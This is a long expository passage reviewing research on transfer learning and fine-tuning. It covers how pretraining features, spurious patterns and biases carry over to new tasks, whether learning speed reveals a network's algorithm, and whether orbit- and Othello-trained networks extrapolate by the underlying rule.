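It seems natural to judge whether A will help with B by comparing their data. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, prove that this can mislead. Suppose the inputs are the same in both tasks, the correct output is f(x) in A and g(x) in B, and both have random noise of variance σ² added. A standard measure of the difference between the two data distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then

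D = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / 2σ²

The same feature can work for two tasks even when their data are far apart. If g = −9f, σ = 1 and f² averages 1, then D = 10²/2 = 50, and a larger multiple of f makes D as large as we like. But a network with f as its feature only has to change one readout weight from 1 to −9 to fit the new task.

They then worked out exactly when transfer helps in a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. The answer to each task depends on a single direction in the input, with an angle θ between the directions for A and B. When pretraining starts from very small weights and has unlimited data, the network ends up with features that respond only to A's direction. With those features frozen and plenty of data from B, the average squared error is sin²θ, which is the part of B that the features cannot express. (An error of 1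 is what one would get by always answering zero.)

For fine-tuning, the result depends on how many examples of B there are (n) compared with the number of input dimensions (d):

reduction in error from pretraining = (1 − n/d)(2cos θ − 1) if n is at most d, and 0 if n is larger

The table gives the errors for an angle of 30° and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, calculated from their formulas for large n and d.

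| Training | n is half of d | n is twice d |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, on B only | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Pretrained on A, features frozen | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pretrained on A, then fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.04 |

With little data, pretraining helps whether or not the features are frozen. With more data, the fine-tuned network reaches the same solution as one that was never trained on A. It does very well on B, but its success is not evidence about A, because the new data was sufficient on its own. Premise 3 fails completely in this case. If the angle is more than 60° and n is smaller than d, pretraining makes the fine-tuned network worse.

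Pretraining can also appear to help only because the baseline is poor. This happens when the directions are at right angles, so the frozen features are useless for B, and n is close to d. A network trained from random weights then overfits the noise so severely that its error can grow without bound. At n = 1.02d, its error is 2.0, while the frozen features give 1.0, the same as always answering zero.

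Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern for frozen transfer in small nonlinear networks. In their linear model, pretraining removes every feature the task doesn't use, so premise 5 would hold there. But the language models that Ravichander and colleagues probed kept information about tense even when their task didn't use it, so the theory is a better guide to how transfer depends on features than to which features real networks keep.

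### A spurious pattern that works on both tasks

Premise 2 fails if B has a shortcut that the network can build from what it learned on A. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) constructed such a case in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the number of a's and only 0.1% for the number of b's. They then fine-tuned the network to count b's in strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so counting the a's and adding one always gave the right answer.

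The fine-tuned network did well on new strings that had the same relation between a and b, and badly on strings that didn't. If R is the number of b's, the network had passed B without relying on R.

When b made up 10% or 30% of the pretraining examples, the network instead learned to count b's properly, even when as many as 80% of the fine-tuning strings had the misleading relation. But its accuracy on b was not high before fine-tuning, and Jain and colleagues infer that it acquired much of the skill during fine-tuning. So the same set-up can violate premise 2 or premise 3, depending on how common b was in pretraining.

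A network can also keep relying on a spurious pattern after transfer even if that pattern is useless on B. Suppose we fine-tune the readout of the c-and-s network, 0.2c + 1.0s, on cases where s is always 0, such as birds on a grey background. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weight of s stays at 1.0. If training minimizes squared error in small steps, the weight of c rises towards 1 but never passes it. The network then answers every case of B correctly, but it still follows s whenever c and s disagree.

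In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a similar argument to explain why fine-tuning can leave old biases in place. To test this, they added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the result, and transferred the network to other image tasks whose training pictures had no yellow squares. They measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture made the network misclassify it. For comparison, they ran the same test on networks pretrained on ImageNet without the squares.

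Networks that had seen the square in pretraining were more sensitive to it on the new tasks. The effect was larger with frozen features, but it persisted when the researchers fine-tuned every layer. Adding the square to more of the pretraining pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but had no consistent effect on sensitivity after transfer. When the researchers put the square into the new training pictures at random, full fine-tuning removed the sensitivity, but training only a new readout did not remove it completely.

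The same thing happened with less artificial patterns. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained networks to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared only with dogs. After transfer to pictures without people, the networks were still highly sensitive to people. In another, networks learned to associate men with "old" and women with "young", and still did so after transfer to a set of women's faces with equal numbers of young and old. Adding equal numbers of young and old men to that set did not remove the association from the network with frozen features.

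Biases that nobody planted can also transfer. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and networks trained on it respond to yellow circles. After transfer to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, the networks were sensitive to an added yellow circle, whether or not their features were frozen. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not, which shows that the sensitivity came from pretraining.

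For language models, the evidence suggests the opposite. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reduced social biases, such as stereotypes, in pretrained models and then fine-tuned them on two classification tasks. Reducing these biases did little to make the classifiers' behaviour less discriminatory, so most of the discrimination probably came from elsewhere, and the fine-tuning data are the most likely source. This is compatible with the result of Salman and colleagues, who mostly used new data that did not train the network to change its response to the old pattern. When the new data contain a bias of their own, a network can learn it whatever biases it had before fine-tuning.

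### What fine-tuning changes inside a network

In the counting experiment, the network fine-tuned to add one to the number of a's no longer gave the number itself when asked for it. To test whether it had lost that skill, Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved its performance on the old task. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (the size of each training step), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that performance and lowered accuracy on the new task. Deleting a few neurons could hardly have created the ability to count, so the network must have kept it. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the activations.

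Fine-tuning can add a small change, called a "wrapper", on top of an old skill. This finding is strongest for small learning rates and for new tasks that the network can do by a shortcut through the old skill. With a larger learning rate and no such shortcut, fine-tuning changed more of the computation.

They also tested the idea on models that write short children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to leave twists out, then trained them to use twists again. With one method of removal, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, then rose to 44% after 30 steps of retraining and 81% after 300. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but took 3,000 steps to reach 81%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only a small number of stories. Still, the difference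 in speed suggests that the fine-tuned models had kept something useful for writing twists.

Wrappers support premise 3 to some extent, because they show that a fine-tuned network can depend heavily on what it learned before. They also show why success on B can mislead us about what the network had learned. The counting network reused an old skill that was wrong for the new task.

Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2020), in *TX-Ray*, looked for changes in individual neurons. They trained a language model with 1,500 neurons in its main layer on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each word in a text, they recorded which neuron had the highest activation. A neuron's preferred inputs are the words for which it came top, weighted by its average activation on each. If p and q are a neuron's preferences before and after a change, expressed as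 shares of its total, the size of the change is the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √(sum over words of (√p_word − √q_word)²)

This distance is 0 if the preferences are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. If a neuron's preference is first split equally between two words and later falls entirely on one of them, the distance is 0.54.

Before fine-tuning, 1,323 of the neurons had preferred words in both the Wikipedia text and the film reviews. Only 675 neurons had preferred words in the reviews both before and after fine-tuning, and 740 had none afterwards. Another 85 had none before but gained some, including "great", "superb" and "dull". Neurons that kept a preference did not always keep the same one. For example, one switched from mostly preferring words related to war to preferring words common in film reviews.

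To see whether these groups mattered, Rethmeier and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuned model and measured its F1 score. This score combines the share of reviews labelled positive that really were positive with the share of positive reviews that the model found.

| Neurons removed | Change in F1, training reviews | Change in F1, new reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The 740 with no preferred words after fine-tuning | +3.65% | +2.80% |
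| The 20 least active with preferred words | −3.79% | 0.00% |
| The 20 most active | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| The 85 that gained preferred words | −3.71% | −3.87% |

Removing the 85 neurons hurt performance on new reviews the most, even though they accounted for only 3% of the total activation, compared with 83% for the 20 most active neurons. The 85 neurons seem to have become useful during fine-tuning in a way that other neurons didn't duplicate. However, the groups differ in size, and a better comparison would also remove 85 similarly active neurons that already had preferred words.

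The 740 neurons without preferred words may still respond to the same words as before. TX-Ray records only the most active neuron for each word, so a neuron can drop out of the results even if its responses haven't changed. Removing these neurons didn't hurt the model on film reviews, so the new task didn't need them. But Jain and colleagues recovered an old skill easily, so we shouldn't conclude that the model had forgotten half of what it knew.

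How much fine-tuning changes a network's features also seems to depend on the new data. Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, compared three ImageNet networks with their fine-tuned versions after each pass through the new training data. When the new images were unlike ImageNet, the features moved away from the originals even in the early stages. The images least like ImageNet showed fruit on a white background. The fine-tuned networks classified them with 98% to 99.8% accuracy, so large changes to the features did not prevent success. But the learning rate was ten times higher for the fruit than for the other datasets, which could account for some of the change.

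Freezing the pretrained features is the most direct way to measure how much of a good score depends on changing them. On the five protein tasks where pretraining helped but deeper layers did not, Li and colleagues found that frozen features typically did worse than a fully fine-tuned model of the same architecture, so changing the features had helped. But we can't attribute all of that difference to patterns learned from the new task. In Yosinski and colleagues' control, freezing the middle layers reduced accuracy even when the network was retrained on the same task those layers had been trained on.

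## Whether learning speed on new tasks reveals the computation

Success on a new task doesn't show how a network did the old one, but the speed of learning might be more informative. A network should learn a new task faster if it can keep more of its old computation, so we might be able to infer what it was computing before from which of several new tasks it learns fastest. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, use a network's transfer learning profile, which is how quickly it learns each of various new tasks, to infer its algorithm, meaning the steps that lead from input to output.

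The method is meant to distinguish between algorithms that use the same input and give the same output in every case. Tests of reliance can't tell these algorithms apart, because altering the input affects their outputs in the same way.

### Two ways to compute 2x + 2

A network that turns x into 2x + 2 might double x and then add 2, or it might add 1 to x and then double the sum. Suppose we train it on 4x + 2. If it doubles and then adds, it only has to change the multiplier from 2 to 4. If it adds and then doubles, it also has to change the 1 to 0.5, because 4x + 2 = 4(x + 0.5). The reverse is true for 4x + 4.

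| Algorithm before | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 | Should learn faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double, then add: 2·x + 2 | one (4·x + 2) | two (4·x + 4) | 4x + 2 |
| Add, then double: 2·(x + 1) | two (4·(x + 0.5)) | one (4·(x + 1)) | 4x + 4 |

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, compares the numbers in an algorithm to knobs that training has to turn. Nobody can locate these knobs in the network, because they emerge from how training adjusts many weights at once. He also considers a network that has memorized an output for each input. It would have to relearn every output separately, so it should not learn either new task faster than the other.

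Morrison and colleagues trace this idea to Edward Tolman, who reported in 1948 that rats learned a route between two points in a maze faster if they had already wandered around it. He concluded that these rats had already learned a map of the maze. In 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies suggested a similar test for what a speaker knows about a language. When a word changes its meaning, someone who has memorized whole sentences has to relearn every sentence that contains it, while someone who knows the words only has to relearn that word.

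### A hundred networks

Morrison and colleagues trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2 for values of x from −50 to 50. Each network had one input, three hidden layers of 8, 4 and 8 units, and one output, for a total of 101 weights and biases. The networks differed in their random starting weights. If a network failed to learn the task, the researchers gave it new starting weights and trained it again.

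They then fine-tuned each network on six pairs of new tasks, kx + 2 and kx + k, with k equal to 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 or 20. They compared the network's errors on the two tasks after every batch in the first pass through the training data, leaving out batches after both errors had settled. If the error on one task was lower after more than 60% of the remaining batches, they counted the network as faster on that task. They assigned an algorithm to a network only if its results favoured that algorithm on at least five of the six pairs.

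Of the networks, 13 were assigned double-then-add, 54 were assigned add-then-double and 33 were assigned neither. Those 33 could have memorized their outputs, used another algorithm or fallen just short of meeting the assignment rule.

As a check, the researchers added pairs with k equal to 32 and 64, then repeated the classification with each of the 28 sets of six pairs out of the eight. The classifications agreed about 85% of the time, but some of this agreement comes from overlap, since any two sets share at least four pairs.

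### Joint and separate shape detectors

Two further experiments used convolutional networks and pictures of shapes. In one, each picture showed a square, circle, ellipse or capsule. The researchers divided the four shapes into two groups of two, and gave one group the value −1 and the other +1. They also gave numbers between −1 and 1 to the object's colour, the background's colour and the object's area. The correct answer was 1 if

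shape × (object colour + background colour + area) > 0

and 0 otherwise. A network could compute the shape term in two ways. It could have a joint detector that responds to either shape in a group, say a square or a circle, without telling them apart. Or it could detect the square and the circle separately and give both the same value.

To tell whether a network had joint or separate detectors, Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on labels that grouped the shapes differently, and on labels that kept the groups but reversed the sign of one or more of the other terms. A network with joint detectors should learn the new grouping more slowly, because it has to start distinguishing shapes it had treated alike. A network with separate detectors only has to give its existing detectors new values, so it should learn the new grouping faster than the other labels. Of 60 networks, 29 behaved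 as if they had joint detectors and 24 as if they had separate ones.

The other experiment used computer-generated scenes of spheres, cylinders, cubes and rings, and a more complicated rule that multiplied some of the colours together. Of the 60 networks trained on it, 20 counted as joint and 36 as separate. A conference poster, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, describes a version with ellipses, in which a network could detect area and circularity either together or independently. It also mentions ongoing work on more natural images.

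Learning speed can also depend on how strongly a network's features represent shape and colour. A network that represents shape strongly and colour weakly might learn any new task about shape quickly and any new task about colour slowly. The researchers would then classify it as having separate detectors whether or not it had them. A decoding test could have given independent support for the classification, because a pure joint detector discards the difference between a square and a circle. But linear decoders recovered the individual shapes about equally well from both groups of networks. This result doesn't rule out the classification, since networks often carry information that they don't use.

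### Searching for the same groups by other means

Morrison and colleagues tried several other ways to recover the groups they had found in the arithmetic experiment. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, either on the original range of x or on values from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600. Decoding did not distinguish the groups either, because x + 1 and 2x are both linear functions of x, and a linear decoder could recover both perfectly from every hidden layer.

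The researchers also used representational similarity analysis, which measures the distance between a network's activations for each pair of inputs and then compares these distances between networks. Networks in the same group were not significantly more alike than networks in different groups. When they predicted a network's group from the networks most similar to it, they were right 65% to 74% of the time, depending on the layer, against a baseline of 70%.

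Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can be changed almost at will without changing its output. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, although the task was about a hierarchy of categories. The task determines the pattern of similarities between activations only under extra conditions, such as keeping the weights as small as possible. Two networks can therefore look alike or different in this analysis whether or not they compute the same function, so its failure to find Morrison and colleagues' groups is weak evidence about whether the groups are real.

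The researchers also learned little about a network's group from its weights. After matching units across networks as closely as possible, they found that the weights were only slightly more similar within groups than between them. They then trained decoders to predict a network's group from its 101 weights and biases, using 80 networks for training and 20 for testing. The highest accuracy in 100 random splits was 65%, and the next highest was 55%. Always guessing the largest group would give 54%.

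Yet a network's learning speed depends only on its weights, the learning rule and the data it sees. If a group reflects a lasting property of the network, that property must be in the weights. Eighty networks are a small sample for learning to find it among 101 numbers, especially when the order of the units is arbitrary. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that more networks might help.

### What the coin-flip calculation rules out

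The researchers also calculated how many networks they would have classified by chance. If every pair were a fair coin flip, the probability of at least five out of six results in the same direction would be

2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 21.9%

At that rate about 22 of the 100 networks would receive an algorithm, and the probability of 67 or more is less than 10⁻¹³. This calculation assumes that every pair favours one algorithm or the other, and allowing for ties would lower the probability further.

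The calculation also assumes that the six results are independent, which is much harder to accept and which the paper doesn't discuss. The pairs are nearly the same test repeated. In each one, the slope rises from 2 to k, and the tasks differ only in whether the intercept stays at 2 or also rises to k. A network in which the intercept tends to rise with the slope will favour kx + k for every k. If each network had its own preferred type of task and favoured it with 80% probability in each pair, independently of the other pairs, about 66% of networks would pass the five-of-six rule, almost exactly the share that did. The calculation therefore rules out pure noise, but not a stable tendency caused by something other than the algorithm.

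One possible cause is the balance of weights between layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed linear networks in which each strand of the computation comes down to two weights in a row, a and b, with the product ab as the slope. If the correct slope is s, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates, leaving out a constant that sets the time scale:

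rate of change of a = b(s − ab)
rate of change of b = a(s − ab)

Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so the smaller weight changes faster. From these two equations, the slope changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − ab). A slope of 2 could come from two weights of about 1.41, which makes a² + b² equal to 4, or from weights of 0.5 and 4, which makes it 16.25. The two networks give the same outputs, but the unbalanced one starts to learn a new slope about four times as fast. Morrison and colleagues cite this work to support the point that networks with identical outputs can have different transfer learning profiles.

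If we add a bias, the balance of weights can also determine which new task a network learns faster. Let one hidden unit compute ax + c, and let the output be b(ax + c), so that the slope is ab and the intercept is bc. Consider two networks that both output 2x + 2:

| | Small weights first | Large weights first |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 and 4 |
| b | 4 | 0.5 |
| Hidden unit | 0.5(x + 1) | 4(x + 1) |
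| Intercept when the slope reaches 4 | 2.04 | 3.91 |
| Intercept when the slope reaches 20 | 2.7 | 14.8 |
| Tasks learned faster | 4x + 2, 20x + 2 | 4x + 4, 20x + 20 |

For inputs between −50 and 50, an error in the slope increases the loss far more than an error in the intercept, so training corrects the slope first and c hardly moves in the meantime. Saxe and colleagues show that a² − b² stays constant while the slope changes, so we can calculate where the weights end up. In the network with small weights first, a² − b² is 0.25 − 16 = −15.75. The slope reaches 4 when a is about 0.98 and b about 4.09, so the intercept is 4.09 × 0.5, or about 2.04. Training mostly changes a in this network, which raises only the slope, whereas in the other network it mostly changes b, which scales both the slope and the intercept.

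In both networks, the hidden unit holds a multiple of x + 1 and the output weight rescales it, so both add before they multiply. But under Morrison and colleagues' rule, we would assign double-then-add to the network whose small weights come first and add-then-double to the other. The intermediate slopes give the same result, so all six pairs would agree on this mistaken assignment, and adding pairs with larger k would only add support for it.

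It is an open question whether something like this explains the 13 and the 54. The networks involved are nonlinear and have more layers, but networks with random starting weights could easily differ in balance. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lazy to Rich* that fine-tuning a two-layer linear network was faster and gave better results when they rebalanced the pretrained network to make its second-layer weights larger relative to its first-layer weights.

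A direct test would take little compute. The units in Morrison and colleagues' networks only replace negative sums with zero, so multiplying all the weights into a unit, and its bias, by 8 and dividing all the weights out of it by 8 leaves every output unchanged. If this rescaling moved networks from one group to the other, the profile would be measuring the balance between incoming and outgoing weights. It would also help to use more varied new tasks, perhaps drawn at random, and to check which task in each pair an untrained network learns faster.

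### The same algorithm learned at different speeds

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared learning speeds in networks whose algorithm they had identified by other means. They trained the networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. Networks are known to solve this task by representing each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and adding the angles. The researchers checked that theirs did too.

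The researchers then varied how many neurons took part in the computation. Ordinary training concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and left about 84 neurons nearly unused. When the researchers rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the computation spread over almost the whole layer. They fine-tuned both kinds of network on subtraction and multiplication, and counted how many passes through the data each took to reach 90% test accuracy.

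| New task | Concentrated | Spread out | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Subtraction uses the same angles as addition but combines them differently. The concentrated networks learned subtraction more than twice as fast as networks with random weights, while the spread-out networks showed no benefit from having learned addition. Both kinds of network had represented the numbers as angles, so the difference in learning speed does not show which networks used that representation.

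When Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated networks, accuracy on addition did not change, but learning subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652. That closed about two thirds of the gap to the spread-out networks. So the concentrated networks were faster largely because they had spare neurons to use, which has little to do with how they added. On new tasks that needed only a new readout, such as adding 7 to the sum, both kinds of network learned at least twice as fast as from random weights, and neither was consistently faster than the other.

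Morrison and colleagues' method compares two tasks within one network, not two networks on one task, so this is not a direct counterexample to it. The results are more encouraging when tasks are compared within each network. Networks with random weights learned multiplication faster than subtraction, but after training on addition, both kinds of network learned subtraction faster than multiplication. Which task they learned faster reflected the shared algorithm, even though the speeds differed greatly. Seeing this requires a baseline from random weights, which the arithmetic experiment lacks.

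### One network, two learning rules

Morrison and colleagues present the hardest case for their own method. They hand-built a network so simple that its weights show what it computes. It multiplies x by 2 and adds 2 times a constant input of 1, so anyone who looked at its parts would say that it doubles x and then adds 2.

The network was trained on the new tasks, 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, with two learning rules. The first was ordinary gradient descent on the squared error. It can reach 4x + 2 by raising the weight on x without changing the other weight, so the network learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. The second rule also penalized the distance between the two weights. This penalty helps with 4x + 4, where both weights have to become 4, and hinders 4x + 2, where they have to separate. Under this rule the network learned 4x + 4 faster, so the method assigns it add-then-double, even though it started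 with the same weights as under the first rule.

Morrison and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that a network's parts determine its algorithm, in which case the method gave the wrong answer under the second rule. They concede that this would also leave no current reason to trust the method's answers for the trained networks, because nobody has found matching parts in them. Better ways of looking for parts might still confirm the groups, and the mistake might occur only in such a small network with an unusual learning rule.

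Alternatively, the profile itself could determine which algorithm the network uses. A network could then use an algorithm without having parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. Morrison had already proposed this as a definition in 2024. He accepts that it makes a network's algorithm depend partly on its learning rule and training data, but argues that this is less objectionable than it seems.

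The definition may help predict what a network will learn easily, but it doesn't show which patterns the network relies on now. The hand-built network's output for a given input, and its response to a given change in its input or activations, are the same whichever rule we plan to apply next. It therefore relies on x to the same extent under both rules, even though the definition assigns it a different algorithm under each. Morrison and colleagues also note that their method can't be applied to a network that is unable to learn, such as a fixed network for early vision. Such a network has no transfer learning profile, but we can still find out what it responds to by changing its inputs.

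## Whether a network extrapolates by the rule behind its data

A network's speed on a new task can depend on the learning rule as much as on what it learned before, as Morrison and colleagues' hand-built network showed. The function the network learns may give different evidence about its earlier training when the new task has only a few examples, because many functions fit them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this evidence to test whether a network has learned the rule that generated its training data. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the ellipse it follows, while Newton's laws explained the ellipse and applied to other problems too. The researchers ask whether a network trained on orbits has learned Newton's laws.

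Such a rule acts on a hidden state, which is everything about the past that matters for what comes next. For planets, the state is their masses, positions and velocities, and for a board game, it is the arrangement of the pieces. A hidden state is also an input pattern, although no single part of the input shows it. Many papers call the states and their rule a "world model".

### The inductive bias probe

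A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some kinds of function when the data leave several open. If pretraining has taught a network to organize its inputs by state, it should settle on functions of the state. The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

1. Postulate a state φ(x) for every input x.
2. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, and draw a small dataset D of inputs with these labels. Inputs in the same state always get the same label.
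3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on D. Call the result m_D.
4. Record the predictions of m_D on a separate set of inputs.
5. Repeat this for many datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They don't measure accuracy, because a dataset leaves open the labels of any states it doesn't contain. They instead calculate two scores, where the probabilities are over datasets and pairs of inputs:

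R-IB = probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether the network treats equal states alike, and D-IB whether it treats different states differently.

Suppose there are four inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 are in state A, and inputs 3 and 4 are in state B. There are four equally likely ways to label the two states. The table shows each learner's predictions for the four inputs, in order.

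| Learner | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the state | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |
| Treats input 2 as if it were in B | 0000 | 0111 | 1000 | 1111 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Guesses at random | varies | varies | varies | varies | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant learner gets a perfect R-IB because it treats all inputs alike, including those in the same state, but its D-IB of 0 distinguishes it from the learner that follows the state. Random guessing gets the same D-IB as the learner that follows the state, since two random labels differ half the time, but a lower R-IB.

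A perfect learner gets a D-IB of only 0.5 here, so Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative. They reverse this scale in one appendix, but also write there that larger values are better. The simplest such rescaling would be 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB. A random guesser would then score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

When outputs are continuous, two predictions are rarely exactly equal, so the probe measures how close they are. In the orbit experiment, the similarity of two inputs is the negative of the average squared difference between the predictions for them across the datasets. The researchers compare this with the similarity under an oracle, a learner that receives the true state as input.

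### Good predictions of orbits, poor predictions of forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions.

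The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeats the previous position.

For the inductive bias probe, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

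They also tested it on force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the star and planet and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the force vectors for the planets in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force, using a larger collection of 10,000 solar systems. To find out what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, and got five formulas:

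| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't include the distance. The search can find the right law from accurate enough predictions. It returned Newton's law for all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled cases.

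Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and a search that can use sines, cosines and exponentials may return a different formula each time because the predictions are noisy. So the formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't have Newton's form, but weak evidence that the network applies several laws. Measuring the error in the predicted forces directly would avoid this ambiguity. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) does this in a similar test with 25 force labels per orbit, dividing the mean squared error by the mean squared force.

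The failure also occurred in systems without a dominant star. The researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and made the test easier by giving it two labelled points from every trajectory it had to extrapolate. Its inductive bias was still poor, and the fitted force was m₁/exp(r). They also gave three 2025 large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor.

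### Lattices and Othello

In the orbit experiment, the state varies continuously. Vafa and colleagues also used two settings with a finite number of states, where they could calculate R-IB and D-IB.

One was a lattice, a row of up to five positions along which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. The network receives only the moves, and the state is the agent's position. The other was the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps some of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network receives the sequence of squares played, and the state is the whole board.

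The researchers trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in each setting. Recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs process a sequence one step at a time while updating a memory, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that work similarly. The fifth, a transformer, can refer back to the whole sequence at every step. After pretraining, each network's top prediction was a legal move every time on the lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

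As a baseline, the researchers ran the probe on the same architectures with random weights. The table lists the untrained network's scores first and the pretrained network's second.

| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
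| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the lattice with five positions, pretraining made every network treat equal states more alike. The scores were higher for lattices with fewer positions, and the transformer did worse than the other networks. In Othello, pretraining raised R-IB for four of the five networks but lowered D-IB for all of them. A lower D-IB does not always mean that a network got worse. The untrained RNN's R-IB of 0.23 and D-IB of 0.99 are close to what random guessing would produce, so its D-IB was almost bound to fall. The transformer's drop is harder to explain this way, since its R-IB did not improve and its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62.

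Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three simpler properties of the Othello board, such as which colour has more discs, and pretraining helped in all 15 comparisons. The transformer's accuracy on the majority colour rose from 75.4% without pretraining to 95.6% with it, even though the pretrained transformer had scored no better than the untrained one on the probe.

They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on the three properties and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better. However, they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published figures for all ten networks gives almost the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. The untrained RNN contributes heavily to this because its D-IB of 0.99 gives it by far the highest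 ratio, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. On these figures, the ratio is not a useful guide to which network will transfer well.

### Boards with the same legal moves

A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones. Vafa and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks group their inputs by which moves are legal. To test this, they split D-IB into one score for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. The other four networks also scored lower on the first kind, as did all five on the lattice.

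The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. They wrote that the network was recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves.

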